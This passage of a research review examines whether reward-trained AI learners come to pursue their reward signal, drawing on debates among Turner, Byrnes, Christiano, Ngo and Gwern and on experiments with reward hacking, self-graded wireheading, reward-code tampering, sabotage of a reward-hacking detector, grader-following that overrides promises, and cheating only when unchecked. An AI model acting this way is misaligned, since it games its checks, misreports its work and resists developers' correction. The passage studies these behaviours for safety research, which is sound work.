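This is a good reply where the match is perfect, but simple world targets rarely match reward perfectly, as the five puddings illustrated. Whenever tidying and pursuing reward call for different actions during training, training reinforces pursuing reward. Byrnes has suggested that a learner might avoid this if it already cares about tidying and understands the danger, because it can then stay away from situations where the two conflict, as he stays away from addictive drugs.

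Some algorithms provably end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every possible situation and repeatedly passes value back from good situations to the ones that lead to them. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually spread back to the learner's current situation and lead it to travel there. Turner points out that the conditions for such guarantees don't hold in life, where a learner that tried every action at least once would soon die.

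### What the essay concedes

A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust how a system tends to act and don't plan with a separate model of the world. He expected similar conclusions for many model-based systems, but he agrees that AIXI would wirehead. He suspects the difference depends on how much of an agent's computation goes into searching through possible plans. Humans are an awkward example for him because they plan ahead and, on Byrnes's account, have model-based brains, which puts them outside the essay's stated scope.

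Turner also accepts that many people value reward to some degree and that a few value it strongly. He guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He defines an agent that optimises reward as one that reliably makes this kind of choice. His position is consistent only because people don't seem to make it reliably when friends or children are at stake. He also says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to prediction error in the brain.

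The remaining claim is that a learner trained by reward need not make reward its main goal. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay on the forum where Turner posted it, credits Turner with showing that it isn't true by definition that such learners seek reward, and that the claim has to be argued for. He later worried that readers would conclude that reward-seeking is unlikely, which doesn't follow and which he doesn't believe.

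The older assumption persisted after the essay. In a retrospective, Turner describes a workshop talk in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented reinforcement learning as a way to produce reward maximisers. A commenter suggested that the two men were talking past each other, since Bengio might only have meant that training searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Turner replied that he was fairly sure Bengio meant that the trained agents themselves would be reward maximisers.

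### Unwilling, or only inexperienced?

Most people don't wirehead, and Turner infers that they refuse because it threatens their values. A simpler explanation is that they have never tried it. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine. He knows it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. He thinks that credit assignment barely responds to hearsay or neuroscience papers, which would explain why people become addicted by using cocaine and not by reading about it. For now, he decides whether to take it using values that cocaine hasn't shaped. After a first dose, his valuation would change and he would want another.

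If people refuse because they foresee a change in their values, only those who understand the danger should refuse, and they should accept a version that doesn't change their values. If they refuse only because they lack experience, understanding the danger should make little difference, and most should stop refusing after a few doses.

The American soldiers in Vietnam fit the second explanation better at first, because so many took heroin once it was easy to get, even though most had presumably heard it was addictive. But most of those who tried it didn't become long-term users, and neither do most people who try cocaine. Lenoir's rats fit neither explanation, because they knew cocaine well and presumably couldn't foresee a change in their values. They seem to have valued the cocaine on offer less than sweet water.

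Portenoy's patient is better evidence for Turner's explanation. Her pleas to her family suggest that a person can try, if only briefly, to protect her old desires even after the signal has begun to change her.

Foresight and inexperience can also work together. In the robot example, pressing the button becomes the better choice once the robot values a unit of signal at more than 2.5. Its valuation stays below that level because it has never pressed the button, and it never presses because it foresees what would happen. In people, abstinence may sustain itself in the same way. If so, it is evidence about learners that acquire other desires first, can predict what the signal would do to them, and control their own access to it. It is much weaker evidence about a learner that encounters the button early in training.

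People also guard some desires and not others. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream shifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. A planner who wants to keep her desires has a reason to resist wireheading, and Byrnes expects that by default she would also sabotage the process that edits those desires. In an artificial agent that process is training, so the foresight that keeps the agent from wireheading could also lead it to resist its developers' corrections.

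### Learning in one lifetime

An older argument in AI safety also uses humans as evidence, and it is easy to confuse with this one. Natural selection favoured people with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those who left many copies of their genes, including the copies their relatives carried. Yet people use contraception, and few make plans to maximise their fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, concludes that even strong optimisation for a simple target doesn't produce a mind that pursues the target. Turner uses the same example to argue against the idea that selecting for reward must produce agents that want reward.

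In August 2022 Quintin Pope, who had helped Turner develop his ideas, argued in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through genes that specify how a brain learns and what its reward circuits respond to. Each person then learned her values from her own experience. Someone who knows a person's reward circuits, way of learning and surroundings can learn nothing more about her values from facts about evolution. Training an AI is more like learning within a lifetime, because both change the learner's thinking directly. A genome also contains far less adjustable information than a brain or a large neural network.

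Pope adds that humans evolved only once, long ago, whereas billions of people are learning values now and researchers can study them. In his thinking about how training shapes an AI's values, he gave human learning about 60 percent of the weight and evolution about 4 percent. The rest went to other sources, including results from machine learning, which he later weighted considerably more.

However, the billions of people are not billions of independent tests, because their reward circuits are nearly the same. Hardly any of them has ever had a direct way to operate those circuits, so the relatively few people with electrodes or fast-acting drugs may be better evidence on whether a learner pursues its reward signal than everyone else combined.

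The comparison matters because a learner can have reason to pursue natural selection's criterion but avoid the reward that drives learning within its lifetime. Byrnes illustrates this with someone who has an inherited love of raspberries and wants as many of them eaten as possible. If natural selection determines the future of that love, she should pursue evolution's criterion for the sake of her own goal by having many children, who will tend to share it. If learning within her lifetime could change it, she should protect her goal by turning down the reward from addictive drugs, which might leave her with no interest in raspberries.

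Pope also argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people want genetic fitness. People in the ancestral environment had concepts of food, pain and one another, but not of fitness. Nobody could value fitness without the concept, and selection can't favour a trait that no one has.

This is a good explanation of why people don't pursue genetic fitness, but it also weakens the human counter-example, because most people form their attachments before they have any concept of a reward circuit. For people who do have the concept, Pope gives the example of a button that would maximise their reward but kill a beloved family member, and he expects most people to refuse to press it. They probably would refuse, but that shows only that they want their family alive more than they want the signal. A button that harmed nobody would be a harder test of whether people pursue the signal.

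## 2022 to 2026: where the brain and a training run differ

A person who comes across a harmless reward button has learned under quite different conditions from a language model. Evolution settled what her brain finds rewarding, she grew attached to her family before she knew she had reward circuits, and she has no way to reach those circuits. In the debate that followed Turner's essay, researchers pointed out several such differences, most of which make an artificial agent more likely than a person to pursue its reward signal.

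### What evolution may have added

In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the human case "pretty weak evidence". Training by reward is a search for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Christiano thinks human brains also do much else that has a large effect on what people end up wanting. He doubted, for example, that learning from reward could explain the details of how people fear death or want their children to succeed.

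Byrnes replied that the code for an artificial agent also does more than learn from reward. It may include a part that learns to predict what the agent will observe, for instance, and people still call the whole agent a reinforcement learner. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* he had written that evolution produced the brain's learning algorithms and reward function, and that each person's intelligence is built on these by learning during their own life. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a revised series on AI that would learn as the brain does, traces even compassion and justice to reward circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In support, he mentions small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that direct parenting and social behaviour, as other groups direct aggression. But he calls his picture of the brain a conjecture and expects most evolutionary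 psychologists to reject it.

Byrnes could be right about the brain and the human case could still be weak evidence, because evolution may have picked an unusual kind of reinforcement learning. Christiano made this point with Bayes' rule in a later exchange. Let H be the observation that people care about the outside world:

new odds that learners usually don't seek reward = old odds × P(H | they usually don't) / P(H | they usually do)

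Suppose that even if learners trained by reward usually seek it, there is an 80 percent chance that evolution would have made people care about the world. The fact that people do care about the world can then raise the odds that such learners usually don't seek reward by a factor of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. Someone who started at 50 percent would move to 56 percent at most. A defender of the human analogy put the same probability at about 20 percent, which allows a factor of up to 5 and a move from 50 percent to as much as 83 percent.

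So their disagreement is largely about whether evolution weeded out people who wanted only reward. The defender imagined an ancestor who cared only about the feelings she got from eating bread, having sex and watching the birth of her son. She would still have eaten, had children and kept them safe, because doing so gave her those feelings. Another participant asked whether she would have died for her children when that would have helped her genes. The defender admitted that she probably wouldn't, and took this as modest support for Christiano's view.

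Neither estimate is based on data. But Christiano's objection makes the human case weaker evidence even for someone who rejects his 80 percent estimate, because evolution tested its reward function on an enormous number of lives, while a company has only a few training runs to test its own.

### Knowing about reward in advance

Children want food and company long before they can think about dopamine. In 2022 Turner assumed that an artificial agent would likewise want things long before it could think about its reward signal, and asked why a robot would think about reward any more than about the blue wall of its room.

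In 2025 Turner added a correction, saying he hadn't understood that pretraining, a language model's first stage of training, would make such thoughts possible early on. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including textbooks on reinforcement learning and complaints about careless graders. It receives rewards, from human ratings or automatic checks, only afterwards. Turner now accepts that training on human ratings "may well reinforce such thoughts", though he thinks only experiments can settle the question.

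His correction removes much of the protection that blocking might have given. In the earlier arithmetic, an imperfect cue held most of the value for a while because it had a head start over the perfect one. If thoughts about the task and thoughts about the grader are both available at the first reward, neither has a head start, and they share the credit from the beginning. But pretraining also supplies ideas such as honesty and helpfulness, so credit could go to many possible goals.

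Richard Ngo, the lead writer of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, thinks what matters is which goal a system learns first. He accepts that training puts some pressure on a system to want reward, and that the system might eventually come to want it. But he expects reward to be a hard goal to learn, because a system doesn't usually observe its reward while it is acting. It can see gold coins or a finishing line when it makes a decision, but the reward comes later. He compares this with people, who learn to care about their children more easily than about their genes.

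Christiano found the comparison unfair because our ancestors had no concept of genes, whereas a modern system will understand reward while it trains. He suggested comparing the wish to have children with the wish to leave a legacy, which people have even though they won't live to observe it.

The order matters to Ngo because he expects a system's basic goals to be fairly stable. A system that already wants something else when it finds out about reward can treat a high score as a means to what it wants. Similarly, a man who found out how to make thousands of clones of himself would more likely do it to further an existing plan than out of love for his genes. A system that treated reward as a means would score as well in training as one that wanted reward for its own sake. Ngo also allows that the first kind of system could gradually come to want reward for its own sake.

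Christiano's reply returns to step 3 of the argument, that training favours goals that fit reinforcement better. People score a system's work according to their view of it, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Because people make mistakes, a system that cares about the task will sometimes score lower than one that cares about their verdict, and training will favour the second. Ngo answers that training has easier improvements to make first. Early on, a system gains far more from becoming competent than from switching to a goal that gets slightly more reward. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, whose essay on AI takeover Ngo was criticising, both gave roughly even odds that a capable system would come to care about reward.

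### A learner that plans

Turner limited his essay to training methods that do not plan. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that such a method can still produce a system that plans how to get reward.

Gwern's example is a neural network that repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to choose the left lever if that one gives the reward, and it keeps choosing left if the reward moves to the right lever after training stops. Gwern then gives a network with memory a record of its past rewards and trains it by the same method while the reward occasionally switches levers. After training, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change, but when the reward switches levers, the network tries the old one perhaps five times without success and then moves to the other.

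A calculation shows why it might wait for five failures. Suppose the good lever gives a reward on 80 percent of tries and the bad one on 20 percent, and the odds that the levers have just swapped are 1 to 500. A failure is four times as likely after a swap, so each failure multiplies those odds by 4. After four failures in a row the odds are 256 to 500 and it is still better to stay, but a fifth raises them to 1,024 to 500, which makes it better to change.

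The training method here does not represent levers or swaps, but the network it produces behaves as if it did. Gwern concludes that nobody can infer from a simple training method that the resulting system won't optimise reward. Conversely, a developer can replace the network with a short rule that involves no planning, such as "change levers after enough failures".

The example can't show whether the network pursues its reward signal, because finding the rewarded lever and getting the reward are the same event, so nothing in it corresponds to rice pudding without the enjoyment. Gwern and Turner had a similar dispute over AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which searches through possible moves with the help of a network that estimates how good each position is. Turner argued that the trained program might be pursuing something that had gone with reward in the past, such as winning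 or capturing pieces, rather than reward itself. Gwern answered that a long enough search reaches the actual ends of games and corrects the network's errors, so the program pursues reward and will give up a stand-in such as captured pieces. Programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead if that makes a win safer. This is a good answer about captured pieces, but it can't separate reward from winning, because AlphaZero can only choose legal moves and can't record a win without winning.

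People plan their important decisions, yet they rarely seem to maximise reward. Seth Herd, who studied dopamine and decision-making as a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks they try to but do it badly. In his account, a person imagines a few vivid outcomes and roughly averages how rewarding each would be. If she considers Nozick's experience machine, she pictures her abandoned family so vividly that this outweighs a lifetime of pleasures she can only dimly imagine. An agent that added up all the rewards properly would be more inclined to enter the machine.

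If Herd is right, the human case is misleading because it depends on a weakness that better AI would lack. But his account also implies that the best human reasoners should be the keenest on reward, and another participant objected that many very rational people give up reward for things they care about. Herd cited no experiment that directly tests the question and doubted that one existed. His explanation also assumes that people refuse the machine because they would be abandoning their families, but in Weijers's survey about a third still refused in a scenario where their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

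Better planning makes an agent more effective, but it makes wireheading more likely only if the agent rates plans by the reward signal it predicts they will produce. Such an agent gives a plan to tamper with the signal an excellent rating as soon as the plan occurs to it. An agent that rates plans using desires shaped by earlier rewards, as Byrnes thinks people do, may give tampering a poor rating however well it foresees the result.

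### A signal within reach

A person needs a surgeon or a drug to act on her reward signal directly. A language model that writes software may work on the same computer as the tests that score it, and changing a test may take one command. Someone who decides against heroin has to resist it only when it is available, but the model could have a chance to change its tests on every task.

Drugs also damage the people who take them, which gives people reasons to refuse that are unrelated to their reward signal. Editing a score needn't damage an agent. One contributor to the debate thought food was a better comparison than drugs, because it has become more rewarding over the past century and people have eaten more of it in response. On this view, people look restrained partly because most direct routes to reward are dangerous, illegal or hard to find.

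It is less clear what an agent with full access would do with it. Ngo listed several goals that could all pass for "wanting reward" during training:

- An agent that wants the highest possible share of the available reward might shorten its training to a single step, get a perfect score and stop.
- An agent that wants to impress the program that predicts its reward might rewrite the program so that it always predicts the maximum.
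- An agent that wants to avoid low scores on particular computers might destroy them.

Ngo doesn't think any of these is likely. He used them to argue that earning a high score by doing tasks differs from earning it by taking over the scoring, and that a system that learns one won't necessarily go on to the other. Christiano pointed out that in every case the agent first seizes control of something it shouldn't, and developers would want to prevent that regardless of what it did next.

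Access to the reward can also give the agent something new to want in the world. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learners tend to want whatever noticeable thing usually came just before the reward. If a large red button on the wall delivers the reward, an agent that has seen someone press it may want the button pressed, and he thinks it probably won't want the reward itself. The agent would then want the button as Olds's rats wanted the pedal. Someone who knew only that the agent had grabbed the button couldn't tell whether it wanted the button pressed or the reward itself, and would face the same problem either way.

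### Appetite, pain and conscience

A developer can use any formula as the reward function in a training run, in place of the brain's hunger, pain and loneliness. Byrnes's series gives eating when hungry as a typical human reward, and because that reward depends on hunger, it stops once the person has eaten enough.

Suppose a woman has six free hours to divide among eating, company and rest. The first hour of each gives her 8 units of reward, and each further hour of the same activity gives half as much as the one before. She gets the most reward, 36 units, by spending two hours on each. Six hours of eating would give her less than 16. An agent that gets 8 units for every hour it spends on a single task gets 48 by doing nothing else. A lifetime of the woman's schedule reinforces three kinds of desire, while the agent's schedule reinforces only one.

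Satiety helps explain why people pursue so many different things in the world, but not why they would turn down a reward button, because appetite wears off for a particular food and not for the reward signal. Hunger and pain would at least interrupt a person at the button, though rats in Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment starved despite their hunger. Satiety distinguishes people from most training runs but not from artificial agents in general, since a developer could also write a reward that wears off.

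Byrnes thinks a more important difference is what the reward responds to. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Nearly all reward functions that developers use are behaviorist, including those for language models, which score only the finished text. In *Self-dialogue* (2025), he wrote an argument between an optimist and a pessimist, and finished it convinced that behaviorist rewards lead to scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while it looks for chances to misbehave.

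A penalty for cheating applies only when the cheating is caught. Suppose an honest answer earns 5, while cheating earns 10 if it goes unnoticed and loses 20 if it is caught. The table gives the average reward for three habits, depending on how often nobody checks.

| Habit | Unchecked 20% of the time | Unchecked 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never cheat | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Always cheat | −14.00 | −19.70 |
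| Cheat only when nobody is checking | 6.00 | 5.05 |

Better checking shrinks the advantage of selective cheating but doesn't remove it. Byrnes also doesn't expect much help from traps, in which developers stage a tempting opportunity and punish the agent for taking it. On his view, the agent would be like a prisoner who still wants to leave after being caught and punished several times, and who would escape if a riot left the gate open and a bus waiting outside.

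Byrnes thinks people often turn out better because some of their rewards depend on their thoughts. He suggests that the drives behind friendship, following norms and self-respect respond to what a person is thinking as well as what she does. If thinking of herself as a cheat lowers her reward for cheating unseen from 10 to 2, she gets more from honesty, which gives her 5. An agent whose reward responds only to behaviour would still get 10 for cheating unseen.

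The table assumes that the agent always knows when nobody is checking. With these numbers, an unsure agent should cheat only if it is more than five-sixths certain of getting away with it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, similarly objected that checks needn't be perfect as long as the agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes answered that he was asking what the agent would want if it were certain, and that good checks might stop it from cheating without changing what it wants. That distinction is fair, but it implies that an agent that never becomes certain could behave well for a long time.

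Another reader thought the argument proved too much, because an agent could learn to have thoughts that looked sincere if the reward function read its thoughts imperfectly. Byrnes partly agreed, and gave curiosity as an example of a reward that depends on an agent's inner workings without making the agent any safer. He also admits that he hasn't worked out exactly how his pessimistic argument fails in people. Until someone does, decent people are evidence that some kind of reward can produce decency, but they are little evidence about the kinds developers use now. Byrnes applies the argument mainly to future agents, because he thinks today's language models get most of their ability from pretraining.

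Scheming is different from wanting the reward signal. Byrnes leaves open whether his agent wants to write a good scientific paper or to impress the people who grade it, though he expects the second. But his argument implies that training moves an agent from "follow the rules" towards "satisfy whatever checks the rules", which is one step closer to the signal.

### When the learning stops

People keep learning, so a first dose of a drug can change what they want the next day. Companies usually stop updating a language model's weights before they release it. If the released model gained access to its reward signal, the signal couldn't strengthen the habit of seeking it, so the process that made Olds's rats seek brain stimulation wouldn't start. The model could still adapt within one conversation, as Gwern's network did with its levers, but it would begin the next conversation unchanged.

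Fixed weights also make it unclear what a reward-seeking model would pursue, since nobody scores most of its conversations. Ngo suggested that it would try to get each conversation into the data for the next round of training, which people would surely notice. Christiano thought training would discourage this, because a model that gave up reward to get a conversation included would score worse in the conversations used for training. He expected the model to act as if the current conversation might be used. Ngo then imagined telling a model that its conversation would be included, and so scored, only if it seriously misbehaved. Christiano replied that the misbehaviour would get a low score, so further training would teach the model to ignore whether a conversation would be included.

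Both of them were reasoning about what training would favour in the long run, but a model may leave training well before that. In the meantime, its behaviour when nobody scores it depends on how it extends a habit to a new situation. Humans provide little evidence about this, because their reward circuits never switch off.

Byrnes expects future brain-like AI to keep learning after release. He compares its designers to parents, who can influence a child at home but not the adult who has lived for years in a distant city. He thinks that with enough time in the real world, the agent would settle into whatever suited its reward function there, and its early training would hardly matter. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), he adds that continued updates tend to fit an agent's motivations to its reward function too closely, until the agent exploits errors in that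 function. For instance, if human approval is part of the reward, the agent may try to force people to approve.

Ngo's question of which goal came first would therefore matter much less if the agent kept learning. Fixed weights preserve whichever goal the agent had at the end of training, good or bad.

### Many tasks, one score

A language model may train on algebra, poetry and debugging in the same week. These tasks have little in common except that they are all scored, which is why Turner made a partial exception for varied training.

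Suppose a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task and attempts each kind 200 times. Training can reinforce a love of algebra on at most 200 of those attempts, but every one of the 200,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what will score well or a habit of doing what the user asked. The number of attempts therefore favors the scoring habit over a love of algebra, but not over doing what the user asked.

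Doing what the user asked and working out what the grader will reward earn different scores only when the scoring is wrong. If the grader can be fooled on 1 percent of 200,000 attempts, the second habit scores higher on 2,000 of them. A broad range of training tasks therefore rules out the narrow motives, and scoring errors determine which of the two general ones training favors. This assumes that the model at least sometimes tries the answers that would fool the grader.

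People's lives are varied too, and dopamine neurons respond to many kinds of reward. But people don't get a score after each thing they do, such as eating lunch or making a phone call. The nearest human equivalent is probably school, where pupils get the same kind of marks for essays, sums and French verbs. Many pupils come to care about marks, some more than about any subject, although they also spend part of each day away from school.

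### Which differences can be measured

Developers can vary many of these conditions one at a time. Nobody could do that with Heath's patients or American soldiers, and nobody can repeat human evolution with a different reward function. Developers can, for instance, leave descriptions of graders out of the training text or put the scoring program out of the agent's reach. After each change, they can offer the agent a choice between the score without the task and the task without the score. How an agent plans is harder to measure, because a network's behaviour often fits several accounts of what it is computing. A motive that appears only when the agent is certain nobody is checking is even harder to measure.

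| Difference | Is the artificial agent more or less likely than a person to pursue its signal? | Can researchers measure the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution shaped the whole brain, not only its learning from reward | More likely, if evolution weeded out reward-seekers | No |
| The agent knows about reward before its first reward | More likely | Yes, by changing the training text |
| The agent may plan more accurately | More likely if it rates plans by predicted reward, otherwise unclear | Partly |
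| The signal may be within the agent's reach | More likely | Yes, by opening or closing access |
| The reward may never wear off, and no hunger or pain interrupts | Somewhat more likely | Yes, by changing the reward |
| The reward responds only to behaviour | More likely to aim at whatever checks its work, which may stop short of the signal | Partly, because success looks like honesty |
| The weights stay fixed after training | Less likely to be captured after release, but any reward-seeking from training remains | Yes, by letting some copies keep learning |
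| Many unlike tasks share a score | More likely, if the scoring has errors that the agent finds | Yes, by varying the number of tasks and the error rate |

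## 2024 to 2026: what trained agents and language models have done

A learner's access to its reward signal is one of the easiest differences between a brain and a training run to change in an experiment. Some researchers have let trained agents set their own scores, and others have changed what a language model believes about the program that scores it. Interpreting the results is harder, because an agent can exploit a faulty score without any concept of a score.

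### What would count as reward-seeking

Suppose a model that writes software learns to edit a failing test so that the test passes. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring. Reinforcement strengthens the habit because it scores well, just as it strengthened pedal-pressing in Olds's rats. The model may have learned only to edit tests when they fail, which needn't involve any desire for reward.

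Better evidence would come from a model that aims its choices or reasoning at whatever scores it, even on tasks quite unlike those where it learned to cheat. Its behaviour should also change when it believes the scoring has changed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) builds on this last point, defining a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour is affected by its beliefs about what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work.

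A model can meet this definition to a small degree, or only in some settings, such as when it writes code but not when it chats. A model that seeks high scores so that its developers won't retrain it can also meet the definition, even if it doesn't want approval for its own sake. Meeting the definition therefore requires much less than a strong drive for reward.

### Agents that set their own reward

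Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave a language model almost as direct control over its reward as the rat had with its pedal. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news articles, judge whether film reviews were positive and do single-digit sums. In one condition, the model answered and then graded its answer between 0 and 1, and this grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an outside check of the answer determined the reward.

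In the first condition, the best strategy is to give every answer a grade of 1, however bad the answer is. If honest work earns r on average, this earns 1 − r more. Training quickly produced this strategy. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. When an outside check determined the reward, accuracy was about 0.20.

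Control over the reward explains only part of the inflation. Models whose own grades set their reward overrated their summaries by about 0.92, while models whose grades had no effect overrated theirs by about 0.55, so control accounts for about 0.37. Models also didn't always stop doing the task when they inflated their grades. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic and still got about three quarters of the sums right, although nothing rewarded it for being right.

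Neither model needed to understand its training to do this, and neither did the rats. The experiment shows how quickly a direct route to reward can come to dominate behavior when it is available from the first trial, which is never the case for a child.

Many of a body's rewards wear off with satiety, unlike a grade. Some researchers have proposed capping the total reward an artificial agent can collect, so that it has less to gain from extreme behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether such a cap protects an agent that can satisfy its needs directly.

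The agent lived in a small grid world where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, it had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing something new, picking something up or opening a door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly:

drive = the sum of the squares of the three needs

reward from needs = drive before the step − drive after it

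The drive starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, and the agent can never collect more reward than this in one episode. Suppose it has an action that resets all three needs to zero. If it waits ten steps after a reset and each need grows by 1/160 per step, the drive rises to 3 × (10/160)², or about 0.012. The agent loses that much reward while it waits, and the next reset only restores it.

Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second grid world, they learned it in 20 of 20 runs without the action and 0 of 20 with it. Even with the reset action available, the best strategy would have been to reset once or twice and still go to the goal, because reaching the goal earned more than any amount of resetting.

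These agents chose their actions almost at random and did not fixate on the reset. When their needs grew slowly, they used it less often than chance would predict, yet their needs still stayed close to zero. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task, not as learning to tamper. The agents may have failed because near-random behaviour already brought almost all the available relief, and the rare reward for reaching the goal had little influence by comparison. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

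The needs themselves were useful. In one setting, agents with needs but no reset solved the task in all 20 runs, compared with 11 runs for agents with only the task reward and 1 for agents with needs and a reset. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in all 20 runs, contrary to Metoyer's own prediction, while a penalty of 0.01 raised it to only 3.

Satiation did not protect the task in this test. But Metoyer used only two tiny worlds and almost the same training settings throughout, and makes no claim about rewards that evolved. The agents also had the reset before they had learned anything about keys and doors. An experiment that taught them the task first and introduced the reset later would be closer to the human case.

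### How far cheating spreads

An agent that uses a button in front of it may still not pursue reward elsewhere. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether a language model that learned to exploit minor scoring flaws would go on to more serious exploits. They trained the model on a series of tasks with faulty scoring, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it the chance to edit the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to do. It edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730, and in seven of these it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A version not trained on the series of tasks never did so in 100,000 attempts.

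That result shows that cheating can spread to the reward itself, but it happened rarely and in an artificial setting. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much larger spread after more realistic training. They taught a model ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other settings. Asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time.

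Neither a habit of fooling tests nor a desire for a high score on the task at hand explains this sabotage. The model may have been protecting its future cheating, or it may have learned to act like the sort of AI that cheats, which is a broader change than wanting reward. In support of the second explanation, when the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated in training but misbehaved much less in other settings.

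Credit assignment could explain this, because the model had different thoughts about the same trick when it was rewarded. But the remedy may be fragile. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites another 2026 study in which documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misbehaviour once a model had learned to hack.

Their own experiment found much less spread. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on coding tasks with exploitable scoring, then tested it on new coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its rate of cheating on one set of these problems rose from 3 to 38 percent. They also gave it short writing tasks with crude scoring rules, such as a thank-you note that scores points for words like "grateful", and its rate of exploiting those rules rose only slightly. This looks more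 like a habit confined to code than a general interest in scores, although the original model already exploited the writing tasks often, which left less room for an increase.

Khursheed and colleagues also tested something close to the idea that earlier values protect a learner. Before the coding tasks, they trained some copies of the model to follow a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat on code, and continuing to reward them for following the rules during the coding training didn't reduce the cheating. On the writing tasks, though, they cheated less than the original model. Their earlier training lasted only where the new rewards didn't work against it. A small model may not foresee how training will change it, so this is weak evidence about the more deliberate resistance that Turner had in mind.

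### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

If a model cares about its score, changing its beliefs about the grader should change what it does. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research made two copies of the same model and gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader and users prefer. For example, one copy trained on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The other copy trained on documents that reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding work and compared their choices.

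The grader's preferences have to conflict with the users', because a model that learns only that the grader likes single quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model can recognise that it is being tested. When shown such a conflict, one model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that.

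They applied the method to four checkpoints, or copies saved partway through training, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This training targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, their choices changed comparatively little over training, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

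In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
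|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In both cases, the late checkpoint did what the grader rewarded. When the grader rewarded honesty, the model usually kept its promise even though, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Good behaviour in such a model is therefore poor evidence that it values honesty. A second test, on falsifying official reports, gave a similar result.

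Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. When choosing between two ways of building a list in code, one model shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average to follow the grader, compared with 33 before it was trained to cheat. The other model's shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so at least one of them seems to have learned to attend to graders as well as to edit test files. This is compatible with the modest spread that Khursheed and colleagues found, because here both the training and the test concerned code.

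The method is more reliable for measuring changes than absolute levels. When the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party. But a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have altered the models in unnoticed ways. Højmark and colleagues concluded that better absorption or recall of the documents by the late checkpoint didn't adequately explain the trend.

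Of the experiments on language models, the promise test comes closest to offering a choice between the reward signal and what it stands for. But the model could not receive any reward, because the grader in the documents was invented and no further training followed. The result is therefore evidence of what the late checkpoint had learned to aim at in earlier training, but not of how it would respond to a reward it received.

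### Why many tasks might tip the balance

*Physics of RL* offers a reason why this tendency might grow in some training runs and not others. Its toy model divides a language model's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about reward and those where it doesn't:

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, and S is its average score in those attempts. L is the "local skill", its average score when it relies only on what it has learned about the task itself. Training increases p while S is higher than L. But skills also improve with practice, and if p starts very small, almost all the practice goes to local skill.

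A simplified example with invented numbers shows how either outcome is possible. Suppose S stays at 0.8, while L starts at 0.4 and closes half the remaining gap to S in each round of training. The model at first reasons about reward in 1 percent of attempts (p = 0.01). Each round raises the log-odds of such reasoning, ln(p/(1 − p)), by S − L.

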